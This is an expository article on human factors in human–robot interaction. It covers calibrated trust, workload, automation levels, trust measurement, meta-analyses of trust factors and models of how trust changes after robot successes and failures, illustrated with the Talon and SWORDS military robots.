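# Human factors in human–robot interaction: trust, workload and predictability of autonomous machines

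## What do people need from a machine that acts on its own?

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, think and act when they work with technology, and of how to design technology that suits them. Its research on robots overlaps with the younger field of human–robot interaction and covers bomb-disposal vehicles, factory arms and driverless cars. Much of this research concerns how much people trust a machine, how much of their attention it takes (workload), and how well they can tell what it will do next (predictability).

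*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) introduces the subject with two American military robots of the 2000s. The first was a Talon, a small tracked bomb-disposal robot that its unit called "Sgt. Talon". The soldiers promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", the medal for wounded American troops, according to a 2007 press account quoted in *Will a Robot Earn a Purple Heart?* One sergeant recalled that it "always got the job done". But it once broke down during a mission, and when an explosion destroyed the robot sent in its place, the sergeant said that Sgt. Talon seemed to have known.

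The second robot, SWORDS, carried a machine gun. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, reports that three of the robots reached Iraq in June 2007 and that an infantry division used them for surveillance and guard duty. They never fired in combat, and the Army never publicly explained why. Hancock and colleagues give a different account, in which the robot was fully operational but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. According to *Gun-toting robots*, an article in National Defense magazine, users had orders to keep the robots behind sandbags in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements". The manufacturer told reporters that there had been only three such movements. Gizmodo reported that a loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and that in the third case a motor burnt out and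 the robot slid backwards down a hill. A company spokesperson quoted by Engadget said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. Distrust was probably one reason the robots never fired in combat, but nobody has shown that it was the only one.

SWORDS was a Talon bomb-disposal robot with a weapons platform on top. Soldiers steered both robots by remote control, and both sometimes broke down. A bomb-disposal robot that stops in front of a bomb puts nobody in new danger, but an Army official said of SWORDS that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and friendly troops may stand close to such a gun. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a machine's failure rate does not fully determine how much people will trust it, even though performance had the strongest link with trust when Hancock and colleagues pooled the experiments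 available in 2011. People also care about what a failure could do to them and whether they could predict it.

Trust, workload and predictability affect one another. A soldier who cannot predict a robot's movements has to keep watching it, which takes attention away from the soldier's own job. The less people trust a robot, the sooner they step in. People who trust it a great deal may ignore it for long periods, which frees attention for other work but makes it hard to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. Very busy people may leave a robot alone without trusting it, because they have no attention to spare.

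Researchers had met these problems decades earlier in cockpits and control rooms. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) starts its history with Paul Fitts, who in 1951 discussed how to divide work between people and machines. The "Fitts list" sets out what each does better, so that designers can make the division once and keep to it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described supervisory control, in which a person directs a physical process through a computer instead of handling it directly. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry wrote in 1980 about accidents that flight-deck automation had helped to cause, and in 1981 Jens Rasmussen and William Rouse dealt with industry more widely. A common worry in this work is that the machine handles the routine, and the person, who has had little to do, must then cope with the emergency. The paper's modern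 example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Spam filters and autopilots both qualify. "Robot" is a narrower term. Shay defines a robot as an electromechanical device with sensors, a processor and actuators, the parts that let it move about or handle things. This definition includes driverless cars but excludes spam filters.

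Robots also differ in how much they do without a person. A person controls a tele-operated robot's actuators from a distance, while an autonomous robot's processor controls them without human intervention. Many robots fall in between, such as Shay's example of a remotely steered vehicle that stops by itself four inches from a wall and will then only back away. Hancock and colleagues point out that robots, unlike most other automation, move around, sometimes look like people or animals, and often act at a distance. Results about trust in other automation may therefore not apply to robots, and in 2011 hardly anyone had compared the two directly.

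Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance means letting the machine act, or following its advice, instead of acting or checking for oneself. Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot can trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

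The most widely used definition of trust between people, from Roger Mayer and colleagues (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes trust an intention. Lee and See object that this definition confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other things that also change what people do. An experiment that records only whether people followed a robot measures reliance, and people can follow a robot for reasons other than trust.

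More trust is not always better. What designers want is calibration, a match between how far a person trusts a machine and how well it performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer properties:

- Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between good and bad machines. If a machine's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% and its user's trust hardly moves, resolution is poor.
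- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with highly specific trust might rely on a car's speed control but not its steering, and on neither in heavy rain.

Poor calibration leads to two kinds of failure, which Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when people stop monitoring the machine or let its output bias their decisions. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the automatic navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground after a day or more off course. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

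False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of the hours without a fault. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, about 100 alarms will sound in that time and only one of them will be real. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is behaving reasonably, even though the alarm is accurate by the usual measures. Parasuraman and Riley also describe what they call abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the people who must work with the result. The human is then left with whatever tasks were not automated.

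It is hard to say whether SWORDS was a case of disuse. If the manufacturer had fixed the faults by 2006, the soldiers still distrusted the robot after the reason to do so was gone. If the faults remained, they were right to keep it behind sandbags. Calling something misuse or disuse requires knowing how good the machine was, and the people who have to decide often do not know.

### Workload and situation awareness

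Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that a task takes up. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. In NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers then combine the ratings into one score. The method is inexpensive and works for almost any task, but it measures workload as people feel and remember it, usually after the task. Brain, heart and eye signals can instead be used to measure workload continuously. Glenn Wilson, a contributor to Hancock and colleagues' 2013 history, argues that these signals are most useful when a person mainly monitors a machine, because there is then very little visible behaviour to show how the person is coping.

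Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, understands that a queue is forming, and expects the van in the next lane to pull out. Automation can weaken the first two parts, as Christopher Wickens explains in the same history. People who rely on a machine too much stop looking, so they miss what is there. People also remember an action less well if they did not come up with it themselves, so even an attentive supervisor may have a poor grasp of what the machine has just done. A person can therefore have a low workload score and still be badly informed.

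### Stages and levels of automation

How much a machine leaves to the person depends on which parts of the task it does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages in 2000, and parking a car shows all of them:

1. Gathering information: a camera shows the driver what is behind the car.
2. Analysing it: the system measures a gap and works out whether the car will fit.
3. Choosing an action: the system selects a path into the space.
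4. Carrying it out: the system turns the wheel.

Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority. At the third stage, for instance, it might list several options, propose one and wait for approval, go ahead unless the person objects, or go ahead without asking. Researchers combine stage and authority into the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages and as it gains authority within them. The degree of automation is a ranking rather than a measurement, and it cannot rank every pair of machines. For example, nobody can say whether a machine with full authority over analysis is more or less automated than one that does little analysis but suggests actions.

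Regulators and manufacturers use a different scale for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels according to the roles of the person and the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
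| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary | Cruise control together with lane centring |
| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when asked | A feature that drives in slow motorway traffic |
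| 4: high automation | Does all the driving in set conditions, and brings the car to safety if something fails | Rides as a passenger | A driverless taxi that serves one city |
| 5: full automation | Drives wherever and whenever a competent human could | Rides as a passenger | None yet; it would be a taxi for any road in the country |

An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car as a whole, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village.

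For the person in the car, the differences between Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most. At Level 2 the system may fail to recognise a hazard, and the driver has to catch whatever it misses. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over, or to an obvious breakdown such as a broken suspension part, for which no request may come. At Level 4 a person can stay asleep even when the car reaches the end of the motorway, because the car will bring itself to a safe state if nobody takes the wheel.

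SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, so a level describes what the designers expect people to do, not whether they do it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a gap between the clarity that the scheme provides and what its audiences understand. They want the scheme revised, but concede that a clearly better one is hard to devise.

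### Operator, supervisor, co-worker, bystander

The SAE roles describe people who use the vehicle. A broader list must also include people who work near a machine or walk past it, and four positions cover most cases.

An operator controls the machine's movements directly, often with a limited view. A soldier steering a bomb-disposal robot, for example, sees mainly what its camera shows. According to Shay, the soldier has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot in a city, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal. Even with a perfect signal, distance would cause a delay. A satellite link from another continent adds about a quarter of a second in each direction, and a robot at a slow walking pace covers 18 inches in that half-second, enough to hit a bomb just around a corner. An operator needs an up-to-date view and a machine that does only what the operator commands.

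Supervisors set a goal and leave moment-to-moment control to the machine, but they can interrupt it or change its instructions. What they see depends heavily on their displays, although a driver using a Level 2 feature can also see the road through the windscreen. Since supervisors act only occasionally, they need to know what the machine is doing now and what it cannot do.

A co-worker does a separate job in the same space as the robot, such as fitting parts next to a robot arm. Co-workers can see the arm but usually not its plan, and they control little beyond their own movements and perhaps a stop button. Knowing where the arm will go next helps them more than knowing how its software works.

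Bystanders have the least information about what a robot will do. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car at a crossing has no training, display or stop button, and can only wait, walk or get out of the way. The pedestrian has to judge the car's next move from its outward behaviour alone, which is one reason engineers work on legible motion, movement that lets an onlooker quickly infer a robot's goal.

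People around the same machine can be in different positions at once, and a person can change position within seconds, as a driver at Level 3 does when the car issues a takeover request. When the gun on SWORDS moved without a command, the operator, with both hands on the controls, would have known that the movement was uncommanded, but a soldier standing beside it would have had no way to distinguish a fault from an order.

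## What makes people trust a robot, and how is trust measured?

Soldiers gave medals to Sgt. Talon but kept SWORDS, a robot with the same chassis, behind sandbags. According to Lee and See, who adapted the scheme from earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, people can base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it for that.

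A soldier who watched SWORDS obey a hundred commands would learn about its performance. The soldier would learn about process from hearing that a loose wire had caused an unwanted movement and that the manufacturer had repaired it, and about purpose from a briefing on the jobs the designers intended the robot to do.

People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who has never seen a warehouse robot drop a parcel may conclude that it has a good gripper, and someone who knows how the gripper works can guess which parcels it will drop. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. When a robot first does something odd, an operator who knows the cause can judge whether it will happen again, but one who knows only the robot's record has little basis for judging. Lee and See draw this point mainly from research on trust between people, so applying it to robots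 is partly a guess.

Performance, process and purpose roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes as the qualities people look for in one another. The match is loosest for benevolence, because a robot has no goodwill towards its users. People can instead judge whether the designers had users' interests in mind, but only if somebody has told them what the designers intended.

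### What people bring, and what they learn

Two people can have the same information about a robot and trust it differently. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model divides trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues, who apply the model to automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. *Situational trust* depends on the current circumstances. *Learned trust* is a person's evaluation of a particular system. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper about power-grid operators, attributes learned trust to both past experience and the current interaction. A driver might be wary of automation in general, come to trust her car's lane-keeping after a year of commuting, and still switch it off in snow.

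Lee and See report some evidence that disposition affects trust. In a 1996 study, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. But trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Singh and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those whose answers suggested they would be complacent detected 53% of its failures, while the others detected 19%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

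A person's disposition affects trust most before they have any experience of the robot, and its influence fades as they gain some. A half-hour experiment with people new to a robot will therefore reflect disposition more than a study of operators in their second year. Reputation also affects trust early. Hancock and colleagues mention military robots that never left their boxes, often because soldiers had heard bad things about them or thought they looked complicated to operate. Those soldiers had no chance to learn from the robots' performance.

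### Questionnaires

Researchers cannot observe trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty ways of measuring it, which they sorted into self-report, behaviour and physiology. The most common method is a scale that researchers write for their own study, often with a single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" A single question is quick, and researchers can repeat it throughout a task. However, they have seldom checked that such questions measure what they intend, and different wordings make results hard to compare.

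The most popular published trust scale is a checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system. Some express trust, such as that the system is reliable, and others express distrust, such as that it is deceptive or that its actions will cause harm. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and combine everything into one score, which treats distrust as the opposite of trust, but some theorists think people can hold both at once. A factory worker might be confident that a robot arm will place every part correctly and still be wary of standing next to it, and a combined score would put that worker somewhere in the middle. The checklist is also too long to use during most tasks.

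Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI for robots. It has 40 items, with a shorter version of 14, and people answer in percentages. One item, as given in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), is "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". This question has the advantage of being concrete, but it is about the robot's record. A person could accurately answer "90%" and still refuse to depend on the robot for anything important. Heron and Lau contrast Schaefer's scale with one for industrial robots that includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy", which captures a feeling instead of a judgement of performance.

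Other scales separate trust in a robot's competence from moral trust, such as the belief that it is honest. The best known is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has 16 questions. Many people find it odd to be asked whether a machine such as a vacuum cleaner is sincere, so respondents can skip any question they think does not apply. This avoids meaningless answers but makes it hard to compare the scores of people who skipped different questions.

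The choice of trust measure can change a study's conclusions, including whether a personal trait appears to affect trust. *Trust in the Danger Zone* describes an experiment in which people read 24 scenarios where a robot assessed whether a situation was dangerous. They rated their confidence in each assessment and later completed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. The two measures correlated at about 0.50, so they shared only about a quarter of their variation. One trait, a belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all, was associated with lower confidence ratings (a correlation of −0.27) but had almost no relationship with scores on the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (−0.09).

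People can also answer a questionnaire consistently without it measuring trust. Heron and Lau's version of the industrial scale had an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1, so people who gave one item a high rating usually rated the others highly too. They might have done the same if the items measured how much they liked the robot. For this reason, *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of these methods, ranks construct validity (whether a scale measures what it is supposed to measure) above all other criteria.

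The timing of measurement is another weakness. In the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled in 2011, researchers almost always measured trust once, with a questionnaire after the interaction, which doesn't show how trust changed along the way. Researchers can instead have people report during the task whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues note that this interrupts the task very little, but each answer is relative to the one before, so a single answer doesn't show how much a person trusts the robot.

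### Behaviour and physiology

Instead of asking people, researchers can watch what they do. Common behavioural measures include:

- following: how often people accept the machine's advice
- delegating: whether they hand it a task that they could do themselves
- intervening: how soon or how often they take over
- checking: how often they look at the raw information before accepting the machine's answer
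- staking: how much money they invest with a robot in an economic game, in which it may or may not return a fair share

Behaviour is a useful measure because it is usually what designers care about, but the same act can have several causes. A skilled forklift driver may take over from a robot he trusts because he trusts himself more. Lee and Moray therefore asked people how much they trusted the automatic controller and how confident they were in their ability to do the job by hand. People tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. If an operator starts relying on it less, he could have lost trust in it or become better at the job, and counting interventions does not show which.

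Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance (which rises when people sweat), eye movements and brain activity. They can run continuously without interrupting the task, but they are hard to interpret. Kohn and colleagues classify heart rate and skin conductance as signs of perceived risk as well as of trust, so a racing heart beside a robot arm might mean distrust of the robot or just an awareness that the arm is heavy. The surroundings can also affect the signals. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) reviews one comparison in which people doing a task in the physical world had higher skin conductance than people doing it in a virtual one. The experimenters attributed this to factors such as wind and humidity. Brain measures may eventually work better, but as of 2021 researchers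 had rarely used them to study trust in automation.

### Attitude or intention?

Hancock and colleagues warned in 2011 that people who say they trust a robot may not act accordingly, and Kohn and colleagues point out that reliance does not always change when trust does. The strength of the link is hard to express as a single number, because experiments differ in how they define trust and reliance and in what else affects people's choices.

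In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, people's confidence in the robot's analysis correlated at 0.94 with how likely they said they were to act on its recommendations. This is weaker evidence of a close link between confidence and action than it looks, because people were rating imaginary scenarios and nobody had to walk into a building on a robot's word that it was safe.

The gap between what people say and what they do also underlies the dispute over whether trust is an attitude (Lee and See) or an intention (Mayer and colleagues). *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) illustrates the difference with a navigation system. You might say you trust it to find the best route at rush hour, then take your usual road anyway. Your attitude to the system is favourable, but you do not intend to depend on it for that trip.

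Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the two definitions describe successive steps. A person first judges how well the machine is likely to serve their goals, which the researchers call perceived trustworthiness. The person then weighs this against perceived risk, which in their model covers everything the person expects to gain or lose without the machine. They call the resulting decision to depend on the machine or not trust. A driver may therefore ignore a navigation system he thinks highly of if the usual road looks clear, or follow one he considers mediocre if he is lost.

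This largely settles the dispute, because Lee and See also say that other attitudes combine with trust to form an intention. The remaining disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how researchers interpret their data. The question "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures trust if trust is an attitude, but perceived trustworthiness if trust is an intention. In the second case, researchers have to observe people's choices to measure trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues therefore distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

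It also changes which cases count as mistakes. Suppose a driver judges her navigation system's accuracy correctly but underestimates her own knowledge of the roads, so she follows it into a traffic jam. On Lee and See's account, her trust is well calibrated because it matches what the system can do. Wisniewski and colleagues would call it inappropriate trust because she should have ignored the system. Their version is more useful for judging decisions, but it treats trust as yes or no, while reliance often comes in degrees, as when a supervisor lets a robot sort parcels and checks one in ten.

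### What the pooled experiments found

Because single experiments are small, researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses to find out what affects trust. Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers had usable correlations between trust and another factor, and eleven had usable experiments comparing groups. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For the group comparisons, they used *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

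Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, and the average difference in trust between groups was 0.71 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about three quarters of the people in the other group do. The robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, had the highest correlation, at 0.34. The correlations were 0.11 for the environment, 0.09 for the characteristics of the human and 0.03 for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked.

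In the experiments, performance also had a large effect on trust (0.71), but that figure comes from only two papers. The robot's attributes had an effect of 0.47, based on eight papers, although they had almost no correlation with trust in the correlational studies. One possible reason is that experimenters tend to compare very different versions of a robot, such as a physical robot and a character on a screen, while the robots in correlational studies may vary less.

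These numbers are thin evidence that human traits hardly matter. The correlation of 0.09 came from seven studies with 727 people, and its margin of error ran from 0.00 to 0.19, so a modest influence was quite possible. Only two experiments dealt with human factors. One found practically no effect (0.01) and the other a large negative one (−0.88), so the pooled figure of −0.02 combines two very different results. An average can also be near zero because one trait raises trust and another lowers it. Hardly anyone had yet studied the most obvious candidates, including training, self-confidence, experience with robots and the general tendency to trust. Hancock and colleagues warned against inferring that human characteristics were unimportant.

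*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), a larger analysis, soon found different results after extending the search from robots to all automation. Thirty studies gave 164 comparisons between groups, and 16 studies gave 63 correlations. The comparisons use *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

| Factors related to | Robots, 2011: *r* | Robots, 2011: *d* | Automation, 2016: *r* | Automation, 2016: *g* |
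|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few studies | Too few studies |
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

In the comparisons between groups, factors related to the person now had almost as large an effect on trust as those related to the machine. In the correlations, the machine's factors were still much more strongly linked to trust. The new analysis covered automation of all kinds, so some of the change may be due to the technology and not to better data. But a 2021 update that returned to robots, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found that factors related to the person, the robot and the context all had a significant influence on trust. "Significant" here means unlikely to be due to chance, so the effects could be small, but the finding is enough to reject the idea that the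 person makes no difference.

By far the largest analysis, *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), covers trust between people. It pooled 338 studies with 2,185 effects, all but 60 of them correlations. Characteristics of the person trusting, the person trusted and the setting all mattered. In the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were that person's reputation and how close the two people were. These findings make it more plausible that human traits also affect trust in robots, but they do not show how much. A robot can have a reputation, as the ones left in their boxes did, but it is less clear what closeness to a robot would mean, apart from cases like Sgt. Talon.

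### Having something to lose

Both definitions of trust refer to vulnerability, but experimenters often pay little attention to what people stand to lose. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues tried to find out whether these stakes matter. They selected 21 studies, published between 2011 and mid-2020, from more than 5,000 records and sorted them into four types of situation. People had to depend on a robot for a task without knowing how competent it was, were asked by a robot for personal information, played an economic game with money at risk, or were close to a large, heavy robot.

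After removing four outlying results, McKenna and colleagues found that the features experimenters varied raised trust, with an average effect of 0.33. The effect was 0.49 where people were unsure of the robot's competence, 0.26 for personal information, 0.26 for economic games and 0.13 for large robots. Only the first of these four effects was statistically significant. McKenna and colleagues conclude that efforts to build trust should concentrate on robot performance when users are unsure how reliable a robot will be.

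The data do not fully support that conclusion. A test of whether the four types of situation differed from one another found no significant difference, so the lower figures may just reflect the small number of studies. The final comparison included only three studies of large robots, for example. Also, few of the studies in the first group varied how well the robot performed. One compared a robot with a tablet, another changed the direction of the robot's gaze, and another had the robot make either neutral or self-revealing comments. In all of these studies, people depended on a robot of unknown ability, and many kinds of signal seem to raise trust in that situation.

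A 2026 experiment by Heron and Lau points the same way. People solved a mystery with a small talking robot that ran on AI software, without a hidden human operator. In one task, they had to work out which of 24 suspects had taken a missing laboratory robot by questioning the talking robot, which answered only yes-or-no questions. In another, they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location and could ask for help. The talking robot was purely reactive with some people, while with others it offered encouragement, responded to signs of frustration and suggested next steps.

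People who worked with the responsive robot gave it 67 points out of 100 on the industrial trust scale, against 39 for the reactive robot. On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI the scores were 77 and 59. People's accuracy on the tasks was not significantly different (66% and 60%). The difference in trust can't be attributed to friendliness alone, because the responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in more of its exchanges (84%, compared with 68%).

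This pilot study's main analysis included only 24 people. Heron and Lau left out five sessions in which the robot could not understand the participant's speech, and no-shows disrupted the random assignment to groups. The study also provides a little evidence on how human traits relate to trust. People with more negative attitudes to robots beforehand trusted the robot less afterwards, whichever version they met.

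### Virtual and physical robots

Physical robots are expensive and can hurt people, so many researchers use simulated ones. This is useful only if people trust simulated and physical robots in much the same way. Dallas and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had conflicting results. One found no significant difference in stated trust or behaviour. In another, people in virtual reality acted less trustingly at first, but the difference disappeared as they got used to the robot. A third found that virtual training built more trust, apparently because people had more opportunities to see what the robot could do.

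Dallas and colleagues ran their own comparison of real and simulated settings, using teams of robots. Each participant had to protect computer servers in two university buildings from intruders and overheating. A wheeled robot patrolled each server room and sent an alert to the participant's phone when it detected an intruder. Half of the participants did this on foot in the real buildings, and the other half did it on a screen, in a detailed virtual copy where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

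Trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups, before the task or after any of its three rounds. But with only 14 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large difference. In interviews, people in the real buildings said they trusted the robots partly because they were physically in the room, but they liked to see an intruder for themselves before acting. One called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the simulation described the robots as assistants or teammates, and said they trusted them because the alerts were accurate.

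In the real buildings, most people stayed in a monitoring room and watched the video feeds, while in the simulation more of them patrolled. Some of this difference may have had little to do with the robots, since walking between real buildings is tiring. Still, people with similar trust scores used the same machines differently, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a simulation to predict how people will rely on a robot.

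Even with a physical robot, a laboratory experiment differs from a workplace. Most participants in trust experiments are novices, often students, with little at stake and only a short time to form an opinion. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of automation in real use, adds that laboratory tasks usually let people only switch a system on or off, whereas operators of the real system could leave it running and overrule a single decision.

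## How does trust change when a machine succeeds or fails?

People revise their trust in a robot as they work with it. A success gives them reason to trust it a little more and a failure to trust it less, but how much either matters depends on what they have already seen. Two people can give a robot the same trust score at the end of a task even though one person's trust has been rising for an hour and the other's has been falling.

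### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this idea into arithmetic. Their model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Trust is the good total as a share of both:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to α, and each failure adds the failure weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's initial attitude toward the robot, and larger values mean a firmer opinion. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The formula gives the average of that curve.

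This example uses invented numbers. A person starts at α = 8 and β = 2, with a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3.

| What happens | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| The robot fails once | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| It then succeeds twelve times | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| It fails again | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |

One failure undoes the effect of twelve successes, partly because failures are weighted more heavily and partly because someone who already expects the robot to succeed learns little from seeing it do so again. If both weights were 1, a failure would still lower trust from 0.80 to 0.73, while a success would raise it only to 0.82, so it would take four successes to make up for the failure. Tripling the failure weight raises that number to twelve.

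The second failure lowers trust less than the first because the person now has a longer record to judge the robot by. If the robot's reliability stays the same, trust eventually settles at a fixed level. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, the weights in the example make trust settle at 0.75, and working together longer does not change that. If a well-calibrated person's trust would be 0.90, this person will always undertrust the robot. The comparison is rough, though, because a trust rating and a success rate are not on the same scale.

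Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick and checked the drones' pictures for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones' threat detectors were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated typical weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

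The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. However, Guo and Yang had altered the two other models so that all three used only the drones' performance. Optimo normally also uses people's behaviour, such as how often they intervene, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the full version would have done. The Beta model also needs regular ratings from people. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

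For most people, the model fit best when it weighted failures more heavily than successes. But it did not fit everyone well. Some people's trust rose and fell in ways the drones' record did not explain, and four people reported almost no trust throughout.

The model assumes that a robot's reliability never changes, that every task ends in plain success or failure, and that the person finds out immediately. It counts a missed threat and a false alarm the same. The order of events doesn't affect final trust in the model, so ten failures at the start of a shift leave a person with the same score as ten at the end. The 100 trials took about an hour, so nobody knows whether the same weights would hold after a month.

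### Early and late failures

Experiments with robots suggest that the order of successes and failures does matter, at least for what people do. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied people who could switch between modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. Drops in the robot's reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more closely related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance, possibly because people who share control with a robot cannot always tell whose mistake it was. This is a problem for a model of trust that uses only the robot's record.

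When experimenters later asked about trust during the run as well as after it, they found that an early drop in reliability caused a loss of trust that the final questionnaire did not show. The Beta model can explain this, since the successes that follow an early failure dilute it. Trust also changed more slowly than the robot's reliability. Yet people behaved differently after an early drop than after a later one. An operator who switches to manual control after a bad first five minutes may never see the successes that would have restored trust. The Beta model does not account for this because it assumes that the person keeps watching the robot work.

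### Slips, freezes and wrong objects

The kind of failure matters too. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score measures how reliable people think the robot is, which is only part of trust, but participants had real money at stake.

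The score fell by 3.4 points after the robot pushed the bottle around but failed to pick it up, and by 2.5 after it froze for 15 seconds. It fell less when the robot smoothly did the wrong thing, by 1.7 points when it put a marker pen in a mug and by 0.7 when it threw away a stapler. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos flask, the score hardly changed, and 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. After correction for multiple tests, the differences between failures fell just short of statistical significance, so they are only weak evidence of a pattern. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because a robot that smoothly throws away the wrong object may do more harm than one that stops.

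People regained confidence in the robot after seeing it succeed in two more videos, even though the robot had not apologised or explained anything. When the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, people's bets changed in much the same way as when it only succeeded.

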